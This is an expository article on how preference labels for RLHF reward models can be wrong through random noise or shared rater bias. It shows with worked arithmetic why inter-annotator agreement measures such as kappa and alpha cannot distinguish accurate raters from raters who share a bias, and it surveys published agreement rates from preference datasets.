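# Inter-annotator agreement and held-out human validation as tests for systematic rater bias

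## Preference labels and the two ways they go wrong

Companies that build language models such as ChatGPT train them partly on human opinion. A rater (often called an "annotator" or "labeler" in the literature) reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. Engineers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

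Developers commonly look for rater mistakes in two ways. They measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters agree with each other, or they use held-out human validation, in which people whose labels weren't used in training judge the finished reward model or language model. How much either check can find depends on the kind of mistake and on what training does with it.

### From labels to a trained model

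*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early account of the procedure. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. About 40 contractors did the work. For most comparisons, the team collected only one contractor's judgement to keep costs down.

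According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers now buy preference labels from specialised vendors in weekly batches, and some also ask the users of their products to pick between two answers. Raters often use a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of A or B before training. The later stages of training now use both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and preference labels matter most for the qualities that no program can check.

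The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.73 gives 0.85, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

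For each label, the training program computes the penalty −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The penalty is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. The program adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over all labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

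Suppose a great many raters judge a pair of answers and 85% of them choose A. The average penalty is lowest when the model also predicts a 0.85 probability of choosing A, so a model that fits the pair exactly scores A higher than B by 1.73, the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is better, so A would score 1.73 higher even if it were wrong.

Training the language model adds one more formula. For each answer y that the model writes to a prompt x, the algorithm tries to maximise

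r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and it limits how hard the training can exploit flaws in the score. No rater takes part at this point. Whatever the reward model has learned from the labels, including any error in them, is now the goal, and training can enlarge the error as well as copy it.

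### Noise, shared bias and their neighbours

A label can be wrong only relative to a target, which is the quality the developer wants the labels to record, such as being correct and helpful. Developers set the target through written instructions, and it can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same choice between two answers could therefore be right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

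Random label noise is error that is independent between raters and has no consistent direction. It can arise when a rater misreads a sentence, gets tired, or has to choose between two equally good answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. One rater saw the same exchange, just a greeting and a polite reply, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

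However, inconsistent judgements need not be random in this sense. In a second dataset, where raters scored prompts for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale itself, because a rater who places most prompts near the top has little room to vary between occasions, but the less consistent raters' scores were still not scattered evenly around those of the more consistent raters.

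A shared bias is a departure from the target in the same direction by most raters in a pool. A rater pool is a group of people whom a developer recruits, instructs and equips in the same way. For example, a prompt might ask whether a certain medicine is safe to take with alcohol. One answer wrongly says yes in confident, well-ordered paragraphs, and the other correctly says no but is clumsy and hesitant. Raters who have two minutes and no reference book will mostly choose the first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common sources of error in preference data. Lambert adds several more, including preferences for long answers, heavy formatting, and answers that agree with what the user already believes. He remarks that such biases often fall outside the criteria a developer would think of giving to raters.

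Raters can share a bias without copying one another or even knowing of one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about one suspected cause, the effect of stressful working conditions on raters' judgement. The paper has no direct evidence yet that stress distorts preference labels, and its numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any cause. Deviations that are independent and centred on the target average out as labels accumulate, but a lean in one direction stays in the average and passes into the fitted scores. If the lean moves the raters' vote on an evenly matched pair from 50% to 53%, the fitted score gap moves by about 0.12. That is a small amount on one pair, but it favours the same kind of answer wherever the lean recurs.

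Correlation between raters has a different effect, which is to make their average less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same group. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the average is only as precise as one from about 48 independent raters. In their model, the correlation does not change the size of the lean, so breaking up the groups would restore the precision without reducing the lean.

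*Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, uses a bathroom scale to illustrate the difference between reliability (getting similar answers under similar conditions) and validity (measuring the right thing). Averaging several readings helps if they vary from one weighing to the next. But if the scale always reads five pounds too heavy, the average will too, and only a different scale, such as the one at the doctor's office, will reveal the error.

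Shared bias is easily confused with one rater's personal bias. The blog post models each score as the sum of the item's true value, a constant for the rater, and random noise, so a strict proofreader marks every text down by the same amount. This strictness doesn't affect comparisons, because the rater takes the same amount off both answers. A taste for particular features does affect them, as when a rater dislikes bulleted lists and votes against them whatever they contain. Asking the same rater again won't help, but asking other people will, provided that they don't dislike lists too. Across a large pool of raters with varied tastes, personal biases behave much like noise. They are more serious when a small team divides the work and each pair of answers goes to only one person.

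A legitimate difference in values is not an error. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. If the target leaves length to taste, both have labeled correctly, and more labels will not resolve the disagreement. Some disagreements only look like differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters may share the same values but be answering different questions, in which case the developer should rewrite the instructions.

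Whether a preference shared by raters counts as a value or a bias can depend on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose nearly everyone in a pool likes long answers, but most of the product's users prefer short ones. Their labels accurately show what the raters like, but have a shared bias if the developer wants to know what users like. To test the two customary checks cleanly, it is best to use a target that doesn't depend on taste, so from here on "the better answer" means the correct one.

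### Two imaginary pools

In a hypothetical unbiased pool of raters, every rater picks the better answer with probability 0.85 on every pair. Raters in a biased pool do equally well on 80% of the pairs. The other 20% are misleading pairs, where the worse answer looks better to most raters in the pool and each rater picks the better answer with probability only 0.15. In both pools, raters judge each pair independently of one another.

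A single label is right 85% of the time in the unbiased pool and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time in the biased pool. Suppose the developer pays for three labels on each pair and keeps the majority choice. The majority is right if all three raters or exactly two of them are right. For raters with accuracy 0.85, the probability of this is 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 93.9%. On a misleading pair, 0.85 and 0.15 are exchanged, and the probability is 6.1%.

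| Labels per pair | Unbiased pool, all pairs | Biased pool, ordinary pairs | Biased pool, misleading pairs | Biased pool, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 15% | 71% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 6.1% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

With enough labels, the majority vote reaches 100% accuracy for the unbiased pool but levels off at 80% for the biased pool. Extra labels lower accuracy on the misleading pairs, because a single label there favors the better answer only through random error, about one time in seven, and majority voting removes random errors.

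A developer can also buy labels on new pairs. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at around a dollar or more, so $30,000 might buy three labels each on 10,000 pairs or one label each on 30,000. More labels per pair reduce the random noise in each pair's verdict. More pairs leave each verdict just as noisy but reduce the error in the reward model, because the model is fitted to all the pairs together. If thousands of pairs set a correct answer against an incorrect one, the noise in their labels largely cancels. New pairs also widen the range of prompts and answers the model is trained on, and outside that range its scores are guesswork. The variety of the new pairs therefore matters as well as their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the labels may teach format but little about subtle truthfulness.

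Adding new pairs from the biased pool does not reduce the bias, because one in five of them will be misleading too, and it may well entrench it. Raters fall for a misleading pair because of something in the text, such as a confident tone, and the reward model can pick up the same feature. It may not connect the tone with the raters' choices if it has few examples, but with many it can learn to score confident answers higher in the kinds of pairs where confidence has swayed the raters. If nothing in the text distinguished the misleading pairs, the model could not treat them differently, and the 71% of labels that are right would push it towards the correct answer on those pairs too. But it is hard to see what would then be misleading the raters.

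Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while labels made by AI models are low-noise and high-bias. The comparison may be right, but it doesn't quantify the human bias, which could differ greatly between questions about tone and questions about medicine. If the rule holds for the labels a developer is buying, collecting more of them will correct most of the errors. But if it fails on one prompt in five, more labels will not raise accuracy above 80%.

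The developer cannot directly check which situation applies. Measuring the share of correct labels requires knowing the correct answers, and a developer who knew those would have little need for raters. The developer can, however, measure how often the raters agree with one another and ask a new group of people to judge the results. Can these checks tell the two pools apart?

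## What an agreement score can and cannot show

Any agreement formula gives the two pools the same score, although raters in one are right 85% of the time and raters in the other 71%.

### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is called within-pool agreement when both raters belong to the same pool. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both raters label the same 20 utterances as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%.

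Raters would sometimes agree even if they labeled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, one rater says "statement" 30% of the time and the other says it 40% of the time. If they kept these proportions but chose at random, they would both say "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the utterances and both say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals the agreement expected by chance.

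Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), two raters searched 50 news articles for wording that could trigger cognitive biases. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles for the bandwagon effect. But one rater marked it in three articles and the other in four, so chance agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.23.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) gives its general form as

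α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It also treats chance differently from kappa, because it pools everyone's labels and ignores who gave them. In the example, 70 of the 200 labels are "statement", so two labels drawn at random from the 200 would differ 45.7% of the time. The raters actually differed 30% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457 = 0.34. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing between these measures, calls alpha and kappa equivalent for two raters with no missing labels. They are close here, but they drift apart when the two raters use the labels in very different proportions.

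Correcting for chance agreement is simpler with preference labels. If the developer shuffles the two answers so that the better one is A half the time, raters will choose A about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so kappa is about 2Ao − 1, where Ao is the observed agreement, and alpha is almost the same.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good score. Many accept data that score above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Artstein and Poesio trace these cutoffs to Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, though he later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers accept a looser scale, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial.

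### How the measures treat one rater's bias

Only some agreement coefficients are sensitive to a rater's personal bias. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audit their own study, in which eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis and three Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5. They had first measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlations for the three pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which they had reported as low but positive agreement.

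Adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't change a Pearson correlation, but alpha counts differences between raters' averages as disagreement. These three raters had very different averages, of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Sadab and Sakhawat computed an alpha of 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.039), so the raters agreed no more than chance would predict. Alpha was −0.109 for the two raters whose correlation was 0.166.

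The raters also differed in their taste for emojis. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points on average and another's by 0.09, while the third showed no clear preference for more. Unlike a constant offset, such tastes would also affect comparisons between two summaries. The study had only three raters and an unusual task, so it doesn't show how common such differences are among people who write preference labels.

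Kappa penalises some personal biases less than alpha does. Artstein and Poesio imagine two stock analysts who often disagree, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". Kappa penalises their disagreement less because it estimates chance agreement from each analyst's own habits, which differ too much to produce much agreement by chance, while alpha pools both analysts' labels. Artstein and Poesio prefer alpha for judging whether other raters would reproduce the labels, but they point out that a "buy" from both the optimist and the pessimist deserves more confidence than a "buy" from two like-minded analysts.

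Alpha's stricter penalty for bias applies only when the bias differs between raters. If all three emoji raters had scored every summary half a point too high, the gaps between their scores, and therefore alpha, would have been the same.

### The argument from symmetry

A high agreement score alone can't show whether raters are right or share a bias. The formulas for percent agreement, kappa and alpha use only the raters' labels and have no term for the correct answer. When a shared bias leads most raters to the same wrong answer, their matching labels therefore count as agreement. For example, two raters who both accept the confident but mistaken answer about medicine and alcohol count as agreeing, just like two raters who both reject it.

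The arithmetic is short. Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer to a given pair with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is p² + (1 − p)², so replacing p with 1 − p leaves it unchanged. For the unbiased pool, p is 0.85 on every pair, so agreement is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%. For the biased pool, p is 0.85 on ordinary pairs and 0.15 on misleading pairs, and agreement is 74.5% on both kinds. With shuffled answers, kappa is 0.49 for each pool.

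Kappa equals (2p − 1)² here, and squaring removes the sign, so raters who do 35 points better than a coin flip get the same kappa as raters who do 35 points worse. A developer who works backwards from 74.5% agreement to the raters' accuracy will find two solutions, 85% and 15%. The labels don't show which is correct, and 85%, the natural choice, is wrong for one pair in five in the biased pool.

Even with more raters, the expected agreement is the same for p and 1 − p. Three raters all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 61.75% whether p is 0.85 or 0.15. The same holds for every other way the votes can split, because replacing p with 1 − p only swaps the roles of A and B.

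Artstein and Poesio distinguish reliability from validity. Good agreement shows that raters apply the instructions consistently, but two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that labeling errors can distort later estimates even when agreement is high.

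The problem also affects tests that compare AI models with people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human raters. In one of its simulations, the people and the models had the same bias. The better model still passed every time and the worse model 2% of the time, the same rates as in the basic simulation. The test could therefore still distinguish the better model from the worse one, but its results did not reveal the shared bias.

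### Stronger and weaker biases

The exact tie between the two pools depends on the values 0.85 and 0.15. Changing them breaks the tie but doesn't make agreement a better guide to accuracy.

When raters cannot tell which of two answers is correct and split evenly, any two of them agree 50% of the time. If one answer in each pair is longer and 90% of raters choose it, agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa rises from 0 to 0.64. If length is unrelated to correctness, the labels are still right only half the time.

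A developer trying to improve a low agreement score might tell raters to prefer the more detailed answer when in doubt. This would give them a common cue and raise agreement. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, that tight deadlines may do so by encouraging superficial judgements, and that similar experts may agree because they share blind spots.

A weak shared bias lowers agreement instead. Suppose 35% of raters in the biased pool choose correctly on the misleading pairs, instead of 15%. Agreement on those pairs is 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5%, and agreement over all pairs falls to 0.8 × 74.5% + 0.2 × 54.5% = 70.5%. The developer sees a slightly lower score and may well attribute it to extra noise. The usual remedy for noise is to collect more labels per pair, but with three labels and a majority vote, accuracy on the misleading pairs drops from 35% to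 28%.

The table varies the strength of the bias, keeping the misleading pairs at 20% of the data and accuracy on the rest at 85%. The last column shows the accuracy a developer would infer from the agreement rate if they assumed that all pairs are alike and the raters have no shared bias.

| Raters correct on misleading pairs | Agreement, all pairs | True accuracy, all pairs | Inferred accuracy |
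|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no bias) | 74.5% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 78% | 81% |
| 35% | 70.5% | 75% | 82% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 71% | 85% |
| 5% | 77.7% | 69% | 87% |

As the bias gets stronger, true accuracy falls steadily, while agreement first falls and then rises. At the strongest bias in the table, agreement is higher than with no bias, even though the labels are least accurate there.

A developer who buys many labels for each pair can see how the votes split on each one, as well as the overall rate. With the weak bias, some pairs would split about 65 to 35 and others 85 to 15. But a pair that is just difficult can also split 65 to 35 with the majority correct, so an uneven vote is a reason to check a pair but doesn't show whether the majority was wrong, or in which direction.

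### What patterned errors do to a trained model

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta studied how random and patterned errors in labels affect a program trained on them. Nobody knows the true labels in a real dataset of this kind, so they simulated one. They generated 3,000 samples, each with one of five true labels and one feature that could take five values. They did this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label, from weak to very strong. Then they added errors like those a human rater might make, producing 200 versions of the labels with kappas from 0 to 1.

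For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and measured its accuracy on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true labels. A real project could make only the first comparison.

When the simulated rater made random errors, the network was more accurate than its test score indicated. It often predicted the true label where the corrupted test label was wrong, and each of these correct predictions counted as a mistake. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so the network could ignore them even at very low values of kappa.

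The result was different when the simulated rater overused the least common of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, copying the rater's mistakes counted as correct. Below a certain kappa, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. This threshold was about 0.55 when the relationship between feature and label was very strong. For moderate and strong relationships, inflated results appeared within the range from 0.67 to 0.8 that researchers commonly tolerate. For a weak relationship, they could appear even at kappas above 0.8.

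Krippendorff's cutoff applies only if the disagreement is random noise, a condition researchers often forget. The simulation shows why this condition is needed. Two datasets can both have a kappa of 0.7, yet one may be good for training while the other produces a flawed model whose test result makes it look better than it is. The simulation has only a single feature and one kind of patterned error, but Reidsma and Carletta found the same general pattern when they used alpha instead of kappa and when they changed the size of the dataset.

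A shared bias can be harder to detect in preference labels than in the labels in this simulation. If two raters give nearly every item the same overused label, they almost always agree, but chance agreement is almost as high. Kappa is therefore close to zero, which gives some warning of the overuse. But if two raters always pick the longer answer and the developer shuffles the order of the answers, each rater chooses A half the time and B half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and their kappa is a perfect 1. Recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter" would reveal the habit, though it wouldn't show whether the longer answers were better.

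Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement coefficients poorly predict how well a program will learn from the labels. They argue that agreement studies are instead meant to check that raters are capturing some observable reality and that the patterns a program learns are meaningful. This defence is fair, but a shared liking for confident prose is also an observable reality, and it can produce very high agreement between raters.

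### Looking for patterns in the disagreements

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's labels are associated with the other's. Random errors should produce no association. But suppose one rater tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, while the other labels both kinds correctly. Among the disagreements, "yes/no question" from the first rater will often coincide with "rhetorical question" from the second, and the test can detect this. Reidsma and Carletta caution that the test can miss a pattern, for example when too few items have labels from both raters.

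The test can only find biases that differ between the raters. If both label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, they agree, so the analysis leaves those items out.

Testing for an association between two raters' labels on the items where they disagree requires at least three possible labels. When the only labels are A and B, a rater who disagrees with A must have chosen B, so the labels are perfectly associated whatever the cause of the disagreement. Many raters fill in a finer scale that is later reduced to A or B, and a developer could use those original ratings instead. A developer could also count which rater chose the longer answer on each disagreed pair. If one rater did so 80% of the time, the two have different tastes in length. If they have the same taste, each will have chosen the longer answer in about half of their disagreements, whether they both love long answers or neither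 cares.

### Adding each rater's stability over time

A developer can also give raters the same item again after a delay and measure how often they repeat their own label. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose combining this stability with agreement between raters, in what they call the reliability-stability matrix:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
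|---|---|---|
| High stability within each rater | Varied perspectives, a subjective item | A straightforward item, good-quality labels |
| Low stability within each rater | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality labels | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

In one study, 16 raters labeled items from four language tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. Each task contributed 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and every rater labeled all of them twice, two weeks apart. On average, the raters agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. They changed their labels on about a quarter of the items, which is a large share, and most studies never measure this inconsistency.

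The experiment did not confirm that the matrix identifies the reasons for disagreement. Two researchers read the items and classified them as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement and stability scores. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that a larger one might give different results.

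A more basic limitation is that the matrix cannot distinguish a lasting bias that all raters share from knowledge they share. Repeating questions helps separate a rater's passing slips from lasting habits, and comparing raters shows which habits are personal. But a rater who trusts a confident tone today will probably trust it in two weeks, and so will the other raters. Pairs in which that tone is misleading would then have high stability and high agreement, and would land in the cell for straightforward items and good-quality labels.

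### What low agreement reveals

An agreement score is more useful when it is low, because disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be. If a question has one correct answer and two raters give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Raters who disagree on 25.5% of pairs must be wrong in at least 12.75% of their labels, so their average accuracy can't be above 87.25%. This limit holds even if their errors are related. Their average accuracy could be as low as 12.75%, because they might be wrong on every pair where they agree.

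Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for validity. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, likewise argues that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. Training a reward model requires less reliability, because random errors largely cancel. A low agreement score still shows that single labels are unreliable and that the instructions may be unclear.

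Low agreement also limits how common a strong shared bias can be. If raters judge independently and the developer shuffles the answers, kappa is the average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs, where p is the share of raters who choose correctly on a pair. This value is 0.49 for a pair as misleading as those in the biased pool, so with a kappa of 0.10, such pairs can make up at most about a fifth of the data. The limit is much weaker for mild biases. If 35% of raters choose correctly on a pair, the value is only 0.09, so kappa could be 0.10 even if nearly every pair were like this.

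Agreement scores can also help identify a rater who differs from the rest. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters agreed 62% of the time on whether a text expressed stigma. In the next round, one of the three raters was new, and agreement fell to 39%. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning raters. Similarly, one of the raters for *BAIT* marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11. Such large differences suggest that the raters apply different thresholds, which a developer can discuss with them or correct in the instructions.

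An agreement score doesn't show which annotators labeled correctly. A newcomer who disagrees with two experienced colleagues may have misunderstood the task, or may lack a bias that the other two share. Training the newcomer to label as they do would raise the agreement score in either case.

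## How often raters agree in public preference datasets

In published datasets, two raters choosing the better of two chatbot answers have mostly agreed between 60% and 80% of the time. Careless raters can produce a rate in that range, but so can vague instructions, differences in taste, or answers of nearly equal quality. Developers can also raise the rate in several ways without making the labels more accurate.

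### The published figures

The raters behind the figures from before 2025 compared much weaker models, but researchers still use those figures as reference points. In OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the raters who labeled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% for a second group hired to check whether the model also suited people who hadn't labeled that data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a lower rate of about 63% at Anthropic, but this is cross-pool agreement, meaning how often the company's researchers and paid crowdworkers gave the same label.

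*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.7% agreement when raters recorded one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared one rater with the majority of three others and found 66% agreement.

Several later projects report a weighted kappa, a version of kappa for labels on a scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels, so a disagreement between "A is much better" and "B is much better" lowers the score far more than one between opposite slight preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) report it for two of NVIDIA's public datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it for MultiPref, which has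 four raters per pair, and for HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts with advanced degrees to rank long research reports written by AI systems.

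| Year | Source | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's summarisation project | Two raters | 72% | Indifferent judgements left out |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Two training raters; two fresh raters | 72.6%; 77.3% | Not stated |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker | About 63% | Weakest preferences left out |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers | 61.7% overall; 69.0% helpfulness; 66.5% safety | Not stated |
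| 2023 | Dubois and colleagues | One rater and the majority of three | 66% | Forced choice |
| 2024 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered | No option for a tie |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Ties allowed |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Equal scores count as a tie |
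| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students | 59% or 81%; weighted kappa 0.40 | "No preference" allowed |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.890 | No option for a tie; filtered |
| 2026 | Hwang and colleagues | Two experts | 55.0% | A tie against a winner counts as disagreement |

Hwang and colleagues also list the agreement between experts in other tests of AI research reports, including 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. Only the ResearchQA figure is clearly higher than the rates for crowdworkers.

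### Why the figures are hard to compare

How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two raters gave the same response to 59% of the pairs. The rate rises to 81% if a pair also counts as agreement whenever either rater had no preference. A third option is to exclude any pair on which either rater had no preference, much as OpenAI did in 2020. The students chose "no preference" 20% of the time, which implies that both did so on about 9% of the pairs and only one did so on 22%. That leaves 69% of the pairs. The students picked the same answer on about 50% of all pairs and opposite answers on about 19%, so they agreed on 72% of those that remained. This matches OpenAI's figure, although the strict rate of 59% looks much worse.

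The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed 55.0% of the time under the strict rule. Hwang and colleagues report that the rate rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie. But half credit on the other 45% of pairs could raise the rate to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% looks more like the result of full credit.

Comparing a rater with a majority also raises the agreement rate, because a majority makes fewer random errors than one person. If Dubois and colleagues' raters were all equally accurate on every pair, 66% agreement with a majority of three would mean about 62% agreement between two single raters.

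Raters agree less when the answers are close in quality. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, several of them similar, and found substantially higher agreement when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement falls from 74.5% to 53% when the gap between two answers' scores narrows from 1.73 to 0.5, even if the raters are just as careful.

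Weighted kappa also depends on how strongly raters state their preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kappa was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones. A different company supplied the multilingual raters, who more often recorded slight preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied the general-prompt raters may have trained them to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Stronger judgements spread the labels more widely, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and therefore raises kappa. If the multilingual raters' labels had been as spread out as those for general prompts, with the same average squared disagreement, their kappa would have been about 0.90. This estimate uses the spread of averaged labels, since the paper doesn't give the spread of individual ones, but it suggests that the lower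 kappa doesn't necessarily mean the multilingual raters were less careful.

### From agreement to accuracy

A developer with a simple agreement rate may want to know how often a single rater is right. If two raters are independent and each is right with probability p on every pair, their agreement rate is, as before, a = p² + (1 − p)². Writing d for 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rater, gives

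a = ((1 + d)/2)² + ((1 − d)/2)² = (1 + d²)/2

Solving for d, and then for p, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 76%. The implied accuracies for the two groups of InstructGPT raters are 84% and 87%.

The 63% agreement rate needs careful interpretation because Bai and colleagues compared two groups that may differ in accuracy. If crowdworkers are right with probability p and researchers with probability q, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The crowdworkers' accuracy is therefore 76% if the two groups are equally accurate, but only 63% if the researchers are always right.

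The formula also treats every pair as equally hard. If instead 46% of pairs are obvious and raters flip a coin on the rest, they agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the others, which again makes 73%. Each rater is then also right 73% of the time. In general, if there are no misleading pairs, accuracy lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula, which for 73% agreement means between 73% and 84%.

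OpenAI's summarisation data give a rough check on where raters fall in such a range. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. The formula predicts 78% for three raters if all pairs are equally hard. If raters had been certain on some pairs and guessing at random on the others, the figure would have stayed at 72%. The data therefore fit the assumption of equal difficulty fairly well, and the top of the range looks more plausible than the bottom.

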